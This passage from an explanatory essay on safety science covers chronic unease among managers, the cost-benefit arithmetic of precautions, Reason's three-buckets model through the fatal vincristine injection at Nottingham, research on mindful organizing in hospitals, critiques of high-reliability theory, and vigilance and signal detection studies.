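But these are the managers' opinions about their own unease and its effects, and a manager who feels that his worrying has prevented accidents cannot know whether it did. The sample was also small, with 27 people, all senior and all from one sector. To connect unease with safety, the researchers would have needed an independent measure of safety, such as inspection results, and some managers who were not uneasy at all. The sponsorship is a further reason for caution, since the oil company was already encouraging unease among its staff. However, the study also reported that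 unease was bad for business, which a company looking for publicity is unlikely to have wanted.

### Has anyone followed this up?

Practitioners seem to have taken up chronic unease faster than researchers have. In myosh's *How chronic unease can contribute to good OHS outcomes*, an article for workplace safety staff, Fruhen says that the idea makes intuitive sense to people in high-risk jobs and that some organizations now use the term, but that much about it remains unknown. AIChE, the professional body for American chemical engineers, has published an article on whether safety leaders are uneasy enough, based on case studies rather than new measurements.

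Two psychologists wrote that their five components of chronic unease provided a basis for measuring it. Ten years later, there is little sign that anyone has done so. Searches of the web and PubMed found no questionnaire for chronic unease and no repetition of the interviews up to 2026, though they may have missed studies, especially any that use another name.

Researchers have measured some related things, none of which would do as a substitute:

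- Enya, Dempsey and Pillay (2020), in *A Study Investigating How the Characteristics of High Reliability Organisations*, can be measured in Australian construction, built a statistical model of how far building firms have those characteristics. This concerns how a firm manages safety, and a firm could do well on it with a cheerful and complacent director.
- *Development of the Fear of Work-Related Accident Scale* describes a pilot of a questionnaire about workers' fear of accidents, including the fear of being hurt again. Such fear is mostly about what Reason calls individual accidents. A plant manager in an office some distance from the reactor may have no fear for her own safety and still lie awake over a relief valve.
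- *Trait anxiety and unsafe behavior among miners with moderated mediation effects* describes a survey that used established scales for general anxiety and job anxiety. One item on the job scale reads "I often worry about not being able to complete my tasks". A miner who agrees with this may be so worried about his output that he takes more risks.

Any scale for chronic unease would have to separate worry about the state of the system from worry about oneself, one's job or life in general, because the propensity to worry, as Fruhen and colleagues define it, can include all of these.

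### Too little and too much

When Flin introduces people to chronic unease, they often ask her how much of it is desirable. In 2015, she and Fruhen proposed that the relationship between unease and good safety management is probably an inverted U, meaning that managers get better at managing safety as their unease increases, but only up to a point, after which they get worse.

Managers with too little unease are complacent. They ignore warnings, play down ambiguous signs, and don't look for bad ones. Flin cites a 2011 report on major corporate crises by Cass Business School in London, which found that boards tended to ask fewer questions when things were going well. Managers with too much unease become so anxious that they make worse decisions or fail to act, and their health may suffer. Managers with what Flin calls "a modicum of unease" keep searching for hidden threats and take seriously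 any evidence that they are wrong. The best level differs from person to person. Fruhen thinks it also depends on the surroundings, and that unease is more likely to be constructive where people feel free to speak up about it.

Flin and Fruhen took the idea from the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, whose 1977 book *Decision Making* describes how people cope with the stress of a hard choice. In that model, how people cope depends on what they believe about their situation. Suppose a gas detector at a chemical plant starts giving odd readings, and the manager must decide whether to keep the plant running.

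If she sees no serious risk in carrying on, she carries on and feels little stress. If she sees a risk in carrying on but none in switching to the spare detector, she switches without thinking much about it. The stress begins when every option looks risky. If she has given up hope of finding a good solution, she avoids the problem: she puts it off, leaves it to someone else, or persuades herself that the readings are nothing unusual. Janis and Mann called this defensive avoidance. If she hopes there is a solution but thinks she has no time to find it, she enters a state close to panic called hypervigilance. People in this state dwell on what they could lose, act on impulse, change their minds repeatedly and think in simple, repetitive ways. If she thinks she has a chance of finding a solution and enough time to look for it, she feels moderate stress and thinks carefully. Janis and Mann called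 this vigilance, meaning a way of making decisions, not the ability to watch for signals.

Flin and Fruhen matched complacency, vigilance and hypervigilance to low, medium and high unease. This is reasonable, but it leaves out two useful parts of Janis and Mann's older model. The first is defensive avoidance, in which a person stops thinking about a danger that frightens her. She can look calm, and even feel calm most of the time. Someone who judged her only by her manner would think she was complacent and try to alarm her, which could make her avoid the problem more. The second is the role of time and hope. In Janis and Mann's model, a hypervigilant manager and a vigilant one can face the same danger and take it equally seriously, but differ in whether they think they have enough time. If that is right, a company could help an overanxious manager without telling her to worry less, for example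 by giving her the authority to shut the plant down while she investigates.

There is little evidence for the inverted U. Fruhen writes that she and Flin "reasoned" that each manager probably has an optimal level of unease, and she calls the shape of the curve likely. Neither reports testing it, and the searches that found no questionnaire found no test either. It is hard to see how anyone could test it without a way to measure unease.

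A test would also have to allow for the possibility that anxious managers are right. Flin gives three explanations for very high anxiety in a manager: the manager may be unsuited to the job, may lack knowledge or support, or may be showing a strong sign that the risks really are out of control and the work should stop. We would therefore expect managers at dangerous plants to be more anxious even if anxiety does no harm. A survey that found more accidents under very anxious managers would seem to confirm the downward half of the curve, even if the danger had caused both the accidents and the anxiety.

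The same confusion can arise in practice. A company that believes in the inverted U can easily conclude that any employee who worries a great deal has passed his optimum and needs help. Sometimes he does. But Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who warned his managers about the shuttle's O-rings, might have seemed too uneasy. Managers can only find out whether an employee is too uneasy or has noticed a real danger by examining what he is worried about.

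The idea is even harder to refute if the optimum varies from person to person. If a manager does badly, researchers who don't know her optimum in advance can attribute the result to too little or too much unease, whatever her level was. In the most convincing test, researchers would follow the same managers over time. Every few months, they could ask each manager how uneasy she felt about her plant and count how many deliberately introduced faults she found in a simulator. Because the researchers would choose the faults, the number available to find would not depend on how dangerous the manager's own plant was. If the inverted U is right, most managers would find fewer faults when they were calmest or most anxious than when their unease was in between.

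### Rituals that only relieve anxiety

People don't usually stay very anxious for long if they can find something to do about it, but what they do may not make anyone safer. The extra procedures and retraining that Reason criticizes are examples. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, he calls this pattern anxiety-avoidance and quotes a passage from the literature on organizational culture to explain why it lasts. Escaping anxiety is rewarding in itself, so people repeat whatever made them feel better after an incident. They won't willingly test whether the original danger is still there, because that would mean facing the anxiety again.

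These rituals look effective because accidents are rare. Suppose a plant has a 1 per cent chance of a major accident each year, and after a frightening near miss its managers require an extra signature on a form. The signature doesn't change the risk, but the plant still has a 99 per cent chance of getting through the next year without a major accident, and the managers feel better as soon as they introduce the requirement.

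Reason adds that rituals often accompany learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they have found that nothing they do makes a difference. A procedure at least lets managers show that they did something. Blaming the operator is also attractive because it draws attention away from the organization as a whole.

Rituals also complicate the idea of a best level of unease. A manager who is very anxious after a near miss may introduce an extra signature, relax, and arrive at a moderate level of unease that would look ideal on Flin and Fruhen's curve, even though the plant is as dangerous as before. People's level of unease is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one also knows what raised or lowered it. Before introducing a new measure, managers can ask which weakness it is supposed to remove and what people would see if it failed to. Both questions are hard to answer for an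 extra signature.

### When does a precaution pay?

Managers differ in how much worry they can stand, but how many precautions they should take is partly a matter of arithmetic. A precaution is worth its cost, C, when p × r × L > C, where p is the probability of an accident, r is the share of that risk the precaution removes, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Equivalently, it is worth taking when p > C / (r × L).

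Suppose a company can spend £1 million on a better shutdown system that would halve the risk of an explosion, and an explosion would cost £500 million. The system is worth buying if the probability of an explosion without it is above 1 / (0.5 × 500), which is 0.4 per cent, or one in 250. That is the probability over the system's whole working life, so if it lasts ten years without further spending, a risk of about 0.04 per cent a year is enough to justify it.

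The share of risk removed makes a large difference, as the thresholds for the same cost and loss show:

| Share of the risk removed | Accident probability above which £1 million is worth spending |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% |
| None | Never |

Anxiety-avoidance rituals belong in the bottom row. A measure that does nothing to reduce the risk of an accident is not justified, however likely or bad the accident is and however much people fear it. Some measures are worse because they add to the risk, as the Victorian navy's polishing did.

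The rule also sets a point at which to stop spending. Suppose the probability of an explosion is 2 per cent, and the company can buy a series of improvements that each cost £1 million and halve the remaining risk. The first three reduce the probability to 1 per cent, then 0.5, then 0.25. Each is worth buying because the probability beforehand is above 0.4 per cent. A fourth is not, because the probability is by then below that threshold. A manager who insists on the fourth may be too uneasy, although she may simply have a higher estimate of the risk.

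Managers rarely know the probability, however. A threshold helps a little, because they only have to judge whether the risk is above or below 0.4 per cent. But the plant's own record will almost never be enough to tell them. By the rule of three, the plant would have to run for about 750 years without an explosion to show with 95 per cent confidence that the annual risk is below 0.4 per cent.

Managers who don't know the probability can still use the rule by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose a manager thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the plant is in good condition, with a 0.1 per cent risk of an explosion, and a 20 per cent chance that it has a hidden weakness, with a 2 per cent risk. The average risk is 0.48 per cent (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2), which is above the threshold, so she should buy the shutdown system. She thinks the plant is probably fine, and if it is, the money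 will be wasted. If she considered only the most likely case, she would not buy the system. The right decision can depend on a possibility that one thinks is unlikely, which is perhaps the best argument for moderate pessimism.

The rule compares only spending with not spending, but when the probability is unknown, it is often better to find out more first. On the figures above, buying the shutdown system straight away brings an average net gain of £200,000, because it costs £1 million and prevents expected losses of £1.2 million. If the manager could first learn for certain whether the plant had the hidden weakness, she would buy the system only in the one case in five where it did. In that case it would prevent expected losses of £5 million, a net gain of £4 million, which averages £800,000 over all five cases. An inspection that settled the question would therefore be worth paying up to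 £600,000 for, the difference between the two average gains. The managers in Fruhen and Flin's study connected seeking information with unease, and it is often a better response to unease than buying equipment.

The averages are guesses, since nobody measured the 80 per cent or the 2 per cent. A manager who wants to avoid spending can nearly always find figures to justify it. If she puts the chance of a hidden weakness at 15 per cent instead of 20, the average falls to 0.385 per cent and the shutdown system is no longer worth its cost. When such a small change reverses the answer, the calculation is more useful for identifying what she needs to find out than for deciding what to do.

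The rule also depends on whose loss counts. If the company would go bankrupt after losing £200 million, and its neighbours would bear the other £300 million, the company's own threshold is 1 per cent rather than 0.4. For any probability between the two, the precaution is worth buying for the company and its neighbours together but not for the company alone. The rule also treats one loss of £500 million as no worse than 500 losses of £1 million, which few people would accept if the large loss included a hundred deaths. British law partly corrects for this by requiring employers to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a precaution can be compulsory even when it isn't worth buying under the simple rule.

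Finally, someone has to think of an accident before anyone can estimate its probability. The supervisor who never pictured the fog would have left it out of her calculation rather than underestimated it, and the calculation would still have looked complete.

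## Can wariness be taught, and does it make work safer?

The managers whom Fruhen and Flin interviewed could pay for an inspection or delay a project. Junior doctors and nurses can rarely do either, but they are often the last people who could stop an accident. Reason thought hospitals could teach them what he called error wisdom, the ability to recognize situations where mistakes are likely and, if possible, to step back from them. He writes in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* that one death in Nottingham, more than any other case, led him to the idea.

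### A fatal injection

On 4 January 2001, an 18-year-old man who had largely recovered from leukaemia came to the Queen's Medical Centre for routine treatment. He was due to have one chemotherapy drug injected into the fluid around his spine, and another, vincristine, into a vein the next day. Vincristine is almost always fatal if it goes into the spine. While a more senior trainee, called a specialist registrar, supervised, a junior doctor injected both drugs into the spine. Staff noticed the mistake very soon and tried to undo it, but the patient died within a month.

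The danger was well known. *Not again* (2001), a British Medical Journal article about the case, mentions that newspapers had counted up to 13 identical accidents in 15 years. Less than a year earlier, the chief medical officer had named this error as one the health service should eliminate completely.

The hospital had many safeguards against it. Its doctors had changed the treatment plan so that patients received the two drugs on different days, and the pharmacy was supposed to pack them separately. The pharmacist had written "send separately" in the log. But ward staff routinely asked for both drugs at once to save patients trouble, and the pharmacists went along with it. This patient often missed appointments, so it seemed kind to have everything ready. The two syringes arrived in one clear bag. Both held a colourless liquid and fitted the spinal needle, and a label partly covered the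 printed warning on the vincristine.

The registrar had been in his post for three days and was supposed to spend two weeks watching another doctor, who was not at work that afternoon. The ward sister had gone home. The consultant was in his office and had asked someone to tell him when the patient arrived, but nobody wrote the request down. The patient came late in the afternoon for a morning appointment. The junior doctor wanted practice at spinal injections, the registrar wanted to be helpful, and each assumed the other knew more than he did. The registrar read out the patient's name, the drug and the dose, but not where to inject it. When he handed over the second syringe, the junior doctor asked, "vincristine intrathecally?", meaning into the spine, but the registrar did not see why the question mattered.

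Reason lists several things that could have alarmed the registrar: he was new, he had no supervisor nearby, he was not supposed to be treating patients yet, and this patient had turned up unannounced. Someone who knew nothing about the drug, vincristine, could still have noticed from these signs that this was a bad time to give an injection.

### The three buckets

To help people notice such things, Reason suggested that they imagine three buckets. The first holds whatever is wrong with oneself, such as tiredness or inexperience. The second holds whatever is wrong with the context, such as interruptions or missing equipment. The third holds whatever makes the task itself easy to get wrong. For example, people are more likely to forget a step that comes near the end of a task or after they have achieved their main goal. They rate each bucket from 1 to 3 and add up the ratings. The scale starts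 at 1 because no bucket is ever empty.

Reason does not rate the Nottingham case, but the registrar's ratings might have looked like this:

| Bucket | What the registrar could have noticed | Illustrative rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self | Three days in the post, little experience of chemotherapy, eager to help | 3 |
| Context | No supervisor nearby, a late and unannounced patient, work outside his permitted duties | 3 |
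| Task | A spinal injection by a doctor still learning to give them, with two similar syringes | 2 |

Reason thinks a total between 6 and 9 should be treated as a warning. His advice to junior staff working alone ranges from "proceed with caution" at the bottom of the scale to "if feasible, don't go there" at the top. A total of 8 is close to the top, and the registrar could have walked to the consultant's office in a few minutes.

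The model is a crude measuring instrument. Of the 27 possible combinations of ratings, 17 add up to 6 or more, including the middle rating of 2 for every bucket. A nurse on an understaffed ward might reach 6 every day, but a doctor who is dangerously tired would score only 5 if the task were easy and the clinic quiet. The ratings also reflect how likely a mistake is, but not how much harm it would do. A doctor could reach the same total before injecting vincristine as before prescribing a mild painkiller, though only the vincristine mistake is likely to kill someone.

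People also have to know enough to rate the task. The junior doctor did not know what vincristine does in the spine, so he might have given the injection a low rating. The model is more useful to people who realize they lack knowledge, as the registrar should have realized three days into the job.

Warning signs are also easy to find after a death. New doctors must often have given injections on quiet afternoons while their supervisors were elsewhere, without harming anyone. Researchers would need scores from those ordinary afternoons too to know whether a score of 8 is a useful warning. Reason does not offer any, and says only that full buckets make an unsafe act more likely. His model may still be worth using if it makes people pause, since a pause usually takes little time.

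Other remedies do not depend on anyone being wary. After the Nottingham death, the accident investigator Brian Toft recommended separate prescription charts, clearer labels and better training. He also wanted a spinal needle with a different connection, according to Patient Safety Learning's *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre*. A vincristine syringe that does not fit the spinal needle protects the patient even if both doctors are tired and in a hurry.

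Britain tightened its procedures after 2001, and researchers who looked into it some years later knew of no further deaths or serious incidents of this kind. If such accidents had continued at the old rate of nearly one a year, the chance of going even five years without one would have been only about 1 per cent, so the risk probably fell. The new procedures are the most obvious explanation, but the publicity must also have frightened many doctors, and the lack of accidents is not enough to separate the two effects.

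### Training nurses to see trouble coming

In 2005 the National Patient Safety Agency, then part of Britain's health service, set up a programme to develop "foresight training", mainly for nurses, based on the three buckets. The agency's *Foresight*, a handout for staff, describes foresight as the ability to recognize risks to patients, respond to the first signs of an incident, and step in to prevent it.

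Nurses worked in groups on four kinds of exercise. They read accounts of incidents and sorted the causes into the buckets. They read short stories about incidents and compared them with times when they had prevented harm themselves. They watched two films of the same situation, one where the danger grew and one where it shrank, and discussed the difference. They also watched films in which the characters stopped and asked the nurses what would happen next.

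Jane Carthey, who managed the programme at first, had previously observed surgeons operating on the hearts of newborn babies. In one operation, the surgeon forgot to remove a swab from around the baby's heart. The scrub nurse told the team several times that a swab was missing, but at first the surgeon ignored her. After ten minutes, she refused to hand him any more instruments. He had to stop and look for the swab, which by then was pressing on a coronary artery. Counting swabs was routine for the nurse, but refusing to cooperate with a consultant was difficult, and a course that only teaches people to notice trouble would not prepare them to do that.

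The nurses' feedback on the training was mostly very positive, but some warned that foresight conflicted with a nursing culture of "ploughing on" to get the job done. This is a serious practical problem because a nurse who stops to think delays patients who are already waiting. Her colleagues will see the delay but won't know whether it prevented an accident.

The three buckets model remained in use after the programme ended. Johnson and Carthey (2011) turned it into an online session for family doctors, *Error Wisdom and Patient Safety*. The health service updated the session as recently as 2023, and users rate it 4.4 out of 5. NHS Education for Scotland adapted the original training pack into a worksheet of questions, *Three buckets model*, for its Flying Start programme. People evidently like the model, but there seems to be no published study of whether patients are safer when staff use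 it.

Studies of similar courses tend to measure participants' opinions of themselves. In *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, trainee doctors felt more able to improve safety in their departments after a course than before it. Stomski, Gluyas and colleagues measured confidence in *The influence of situation awareness training on nurses' confidence about patient safety*. This is a strange way to judge training in wariness, because a course that shows nurses how easily they could harm a patient may well make them less confident.

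Airlines have more experience of such training. Since the 1980s they have taught pilots crew resource management, which covers communicating, sharing decisions and challenging one another. Britain's regulator decided to introduce it after the 1989 crash at Kegworth, in which the pilots shut down their working engine while the other was on fire. Flin notes that there were only a few scientific studies at the time of whether it worked. Fatal crashes are now too rare to settle the question. Hospitals have more errors to count, and studies there have generally found that staff with better skills of this kind perform better, though the results are patchy.

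Flin is more doubtful about managers. She writes that it is "still to be determined" whether anyone can develop chronic unease in them, and suggests that the idea may be more useful for choosing managers than training them. This would make sense if pessimism and a propensity to worry are lasting traits. She wants organizations to measure people's knowledge and attitudes before a course and assign them to it at random, which would at least separate the effect of the course from the effect of who signs up for it.

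### Does training shift the blame?

Some of the nurses thought foresight training shifted the focus from fixing the system to fixing the staff. Reason calls this a misperception, but their worry is reasonable. The sociologist Silbey (2009) argues in *Taming Prometheus* that talk of safety culture often makes the workers with the least authority responsible for safety. Such talk can also make a dangerous technology seem manageable when a company might do better to use less of it.

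Her main example is BP, whose refinery in Texas City exploded in 2005, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. BP named tired workers as a root cause. An independent panel pointed out that they were tired because managers relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. Even if BP had taught those workers to notice their own exhaustion, they could have rated themselves 3 out of 3 and still continued the shift.

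Reason replies that no hospital can find all its latent conditions, and reforms take years. In the meantime, junior doctors and nurses will remain the last line of defence, with no power to change the system and nothing to help them. He also insists that training will fade unless managers support it. His model is an Australian mining company that asked workers to stop and think before a risky job. Supervisors asked them every day when they had done so, and reported the answers at weekly management meetings. Managers acted on cases with wider implications and told the workers what they had done, and someone at head office supervised the scheme full-time.

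This is a good argument for helping people like the registrar, but it does not show what will happen to them after the next accident. A manager who wants to blame a nurse can now point out that she attended a course on foresight. Reason predicted that hospitals would come to celebrate staff who rescued patients from bad systems, that these rescues would hide the faults from managers, and that managers, lawyers and patients' families would eventually turn on the staff again. One way to judge a training scheme is therefore to ask what has changed above the level of the people it trains, such as the weekly task that managers had in the mining company.

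### Do watchful hospital units harm fewer patients?

If wariness is partly a matter of how people work together, researchers can measure it without asking anyone how uneasy they feel. Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe did this in a 2007 study that introduced the Safety Organizing Scale, a nine-item questionnaire completed by 1,685 nurses in 125 units at 13 American hospitals. Some items asked, for example, how far the nurses in a unit discussed mistakes and how to prevent them, identified activities they did not want to go wrong, and told the next shift what to look out for. Others asked whether they knew one another's skills and pooled their expertise in a crisis. These practices come from Weick and Sutcliffe's account of high-reliability organizations. Vogus and Sutcliffe call them safety organizing, though later writers often call them mindful organizing.

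Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and fewer patient falls over the next six months. A second study that year, in 78 units, found that the link between scores and medication errors was stronger where nurses trusted their manager or where the unit used standard care plans. This fits Reason's view that watchful individuals need an organization that supports them.

The design had two advantages over the Berkeley studies. Vogus and Sutcliffe looked at ordinary units, not ones picked for their excellent records, and they measured the practices before counting the harm. But the scale has little to do with worry, so a cheerful group of nurses who discuss their mistakes could get a high score.

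Another difficulty is that the hospitals counted only reported errors. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson found that the better-led hospital units she studied seemed to make more medication errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to admit them. If watchful units also report more of their errors, the true difference in the 2007 studies was larger than it looked. It could instead be smaller if nurses who talk easily to one another correct minor errors without reporting them.

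Later results are less encouraging. Dietmar Ausserhofer and colleagues used the same scale in 2013 with about 1,600 nurses in 35 Swiss hospitals. After adjusting for other features of the units, they found that scores predicted none of the seven outcomes they examined, which included medication errors, falls and infections. The best predictor was how often nurses had to skip necessary care for lack of time. Perhaps nurses who have enough time both look after patients properly and discuss what might go wrong, and some of the apparent benefit of the discussion comes from having that time.

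In *Doing No Harm*, Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick cite several studies of a related measure, safety climate, which is what staff think of their organization's safety policies and their leaders' commitment to them. Hospitals and units with a better climate had fewer treatment errors, infections or preventable complications. These are also correlations, and causation could run the other way, since nurses in a unit where little goes wrong have good reason to say their leaders take safety seriously. On the other hand, a bad accident could make everyone in a dangerous unit more watchful, which would hide some of the benefit of watchfulness.

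Experiments would help, but there are few. Some hospitals have sent executives to visit wards and ask staff about risks to patients. A 2005 randomized trial of these visits measured nurses' attitudes to safety but not harm to patients. Tucker and Sara Singer later ran a larger experiment, randomly choosing 19 hospitals to carry out an 18-month programme of this kind. Afterwards, nurses in those hospitals rated their unit's performance on improving safety lower, on average, than nurses elsewhere did. The programme worked better where senior managers took responsibility for getting problems solved, and where units began with easy ones. It seems that asking people what worries them can do harm if nobody acts on the answers.

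### Accidents too rare to count

Ideally, researchers would teach mindful organizing to randomly chosen units and compare their deaths from serious accidents with those in untrained units. Suppose one unit in a hundred has such an accident each year, and the training halves the risk. Researchers would need to follow about 4,700 trained units and as many untrained ones for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. If they counted medication errors instead, and the training reduced them from ten a year per unit to eight, about 35 units of each kind would be enough, or somewhat more if error rates varied a lot between units.

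Researchers understandably count common errors, but a company can reduce its common accidents while its rare ones become more likely. BP's personal injury rates were improving before the Texas City explosion, and its managers took them as evidence that the refineries were safe. Those rates mostly measured slips, falls and similar injuries, which have little to do with the risk of an explosion.

The vincristine case may be more favourable to the researchers, because giving a drug by the wrong route is itself a medication error. A unit that makes fewer ordinary drug errors probably has more reliable checks, and the same checks protect patients from the fatal errors. Small accidents are therefore a good guide to large ones only when the same defences prevent both.

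### Do anxious people have fewer accidents?

Some evidence on worry itself comes from a study of people born in Britain in one week of March 1946. William Lee, Michael Wadsworth and Matthew Hotopf reported in 2006 that those whose teachers had judged them less anxious at 13 were several times as likely to die in an accident by the age of 25. After 25, the more anxious people had a higher death rate, mainly from illness. The researchers suggested that anxiety may protect people when they are young but harm their health later.

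The teachers made their judgements years before the deaths, so the accidents cannot have caused the anxiety. But well under one in a hundred people in either group died in an accident by 25, so a handful more deaths could change the result considerably. Anxious teenagers may also have differed in other ways, such as driving less.

The study is also only distantly related to chronic unease. Young people mostly die in what Reason calls individual accidents, many of which a person can avoid by staying off motorcycles. To prevent an explosion, a plant manager has to find a fault that other people may have overlooked and then persuade someone to pay for the repair. The study does make it more plausible that worry can be useful. It is also consistent with what the energy managers told Fruhen and Flin, that unease was good for safety but bad for the managers themselves.

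### Reliable by definition?

Critics of high-reliability research think it goes wrong earlier, when researchers decide which organizations are reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested its claims on the American nuclear arsenal, which looked like an excellent example because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he obtained secret records through freedom of information requests and found repeated near misses. According to Silbey's summary, people broke the safety rules during the Cuban missile crisis and again during an alert in 1973. Rivalry between military units and fear of publicity led them to hide what had happened, so their superiors learned little from the incidents.

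Sagan also questioned the idea that backups make a system safer. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four went off and scattered radioactive debris, though there was no nuclear explosion. The weapons were in the air because the Air Force was flying armed bombers as a backup, so that it could strike back even if an attack destroyed its other weapons.

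Silbey concludes that only chance prevented a nuclear explosion in these crises. That is probably too strong, at least for Thule, because designers had tried to ensure that an accidental explosion of this kind would not set off a nuclear one. But Sagan's evidence shows that an organization can have a perfect record of avoiding the most feared accident without having the habits that are supposed to explain that record.

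Silbey also complains that researchers have protected their theory from being proved wrong. When an organization with the right features has an accident, she writes, they blame poor management or change the criteria. Researchers first said that high-reliability organizations could not risk learning by trial and error, but later praised them for doing so. She also cites a comparison of several such organizations and a study of two nuclear plants, which together found no culture common to all high-reliability organizations.

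La Porte replied to Sagan in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that the Berkeley group had set out to describe how some unusual organizations worked, and had never claimed that others could prevent all accidents by copying them. His objection is fair for the early research, but most readers care about whether copying these organizations makes work safer. A description alone gives a hospital no reason to expect fewer deaths from adopting the five habits.

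Vogus and colleagues do want hospitals to adopt such practices, but they accept some of the criticism. Silbey had objected that writers on safety culture imagine everyone in an organization sharing the same values, when people have conflicting interests and unequal power. Vogus and colleagues agree that surgeons, nurses and pharmacists give safety different priorities and disagree about what counts as an error. They call a shared safety culture "at best" a "transient monolith", which leaders have to keep rebuilding as other priorities compete with it. They also recognize that leaders can be wrong as well as careless, and need to make it safe for people below them to say so. This is more believable than a hospital in which everybody agrees. But Vogus and colleagues still rely on leaders to create the conditions for safety, and say less about what happens when the leaders' own interests get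 in the way, as they did when BP saved money on staff.

### Studying what goes right

The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel objects to concentrating on failure. In the traditional approach, which he calls Safety-I, safety means having as few bad outcomes as possible, and investigators look for the causes of those that occur. If an operation goes wrong once in 10,000 times, they study the one failure and ignore the other 9,999 cases. Hollnagel thinks that things go right because people constantly adjust their work to conditions the rule-writers did not foresee, and that the same adjustments sometimes lead to accidents. In his alternative, Safety-II, safety means the ability to succeed under varying conditions, and researchers study everyday work to see how people manage it. On this view, chronic unease directs attention to the wrong cases. A company preoccupied with failure may respond to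 each one with a new rule, and so take away the freedom to adjust that normally keeps its work safe.

Much of this is true, but Weick had already made the same point when he called safety a dynamic non-event, and Reason agreed with him. In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, Reason warns managers that trying to eliminate variation in what people do undermines "the system's most important safeguards". In the heart operations that Carthey and her colleagues observed, teams met an average of seven problems per operation, and the teams with the best results were those that recovered well, rather than those that made no errors. Thinking about failure made one surgeon there more flexible. He knew that he had never successfully repaired a rare arrangement of arteries, so he asked a colleague with a better record to operate on the baby, even though other surgeons expected a good consultant to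 cope with anything.

Learning from success is also risky, because people can succeed by luck, as NASA did before Challenger. Staff on the Nottingham ward had found a way to spare patients an extra wait, and on most days a researcher watching them would have seen sensible people adapting a clumsy rule to real conditions. To learn that the rule kept two syringes apart, she would have had to ask what could go wrong if they arrived together.

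## How long can people stay alert for rare events?

A researcher needs to ask only once what could go wrong if two syringes arrive in the same bag, but a nurse watching for the mistake has to check every bag, and nearly all of them will be correct. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching like this vigilance, or sustained attention, and they measure its decline in minutes. Chronic unease is an attitude that a manager can hold for years, even while she is thinking about other things. Fruhen and Flin count vigilance as one component of unease, but someone can worry about a plant for decades without being able to watch a dial attentively for an hour.

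Experiments on tired or bored observers therefore show how much watching an uneasy manager can reasonably expect from her staff, but not how long unease lasts. Experiments on expectations are more relevant to unease, because managers, like radar operators, learn from experience how rarely anything happens.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips of German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as a patrol went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory. He had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when its pointer, which moved in regular steps,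 took a double step. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly.

Other researchers have found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

Mackworth also looked for remedies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a company that responds to a near miss by telling everyone to be more careful may not make them more alert.

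### Failing to notice and declining to report

*Beyond detection rate* warns that the detection rate alone can't show why detections have fallen. If an inspector starts to miss faulty welds, she may have become worse at telling them from sound ones, or she may tell them apart as well as ever but want stronger evidence before she reports one.

Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by also counting false alarms. It assumes that each weld gives the inspector an impression of how faulty it is, and that this impression varies randomly around a higher average for faulty welds than for sound ones. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is how strong an impression she needs before she reports a fault, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If H is the share of faulty welds she reports and F is the share of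 sound welds she wrongly reports, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Some invented figures show how the causes differ:

| Inspector's state | Faulty welds reported | Sound welds wrongly reported | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Stricter criterion | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
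| Lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Not looking half the time | 42% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The last row is a problem for researchers because an inspector who daydreams through half her shift seems to have lost sensitivity and adopted a stricter criterion, although neither her sensitivity nor her criterion has changed while she is looking.

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether sensitivity really falls during a watch. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that it did, with an average effect size of 0.71, which is fairly large. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in many modern experiments make almost no false alarms, so a stricter criterion can reduce only the hits, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. In their experiment, people watched for words naming four-legged animals, and one group also saw words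 for other creatures, to tempt them into false alarms. When the researchers compared the targets with only these tempting words, the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the measured losses are artefacts, but think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

The stricter criterion matters more for chronic unease, because the criterion partly depends on what people expect. One explanation is that people start a watch expecting more signals than there are, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supports this. Learning the true rate makes these observers miss more signals. Similarly, a manager who has read a thousand satisfactory inspection reports has correctly learned that bad ones are rare, and she will probably want more evidence before she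 believes one.

Several experiments also found that when signals were rare for everyone, people who had trained with frequent signals did better than people who had trained with rare ones. These effects lasted for laboratory sessions, not careers, but they fit the energy managers' view that experience contributes to unease.

### Are watchers exhausted or bored?

There are two main accounts of why people stop noticing rare events. The depletion account is that watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. The understimulation account is that watching is so dull that attention drifts to something else. One way to test these accounts is to make the task more demanding, which should worsen the decline in detection if people are exhausted and reduce it if they are bored.

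The results are mixed. People's performance falls faster when they have to judge more events per minute, and it suffers when events come at irregular times, so they can't rest in between. Both findings favour depletion. But Adams and his colleagues found little or no decline over several hours when people monitored up to 36 sources, although the people missed many signals throughout. Loeb and his colleagues found that making a task more demanding helped only up to a fairly low level of demand and did harm beyond it.

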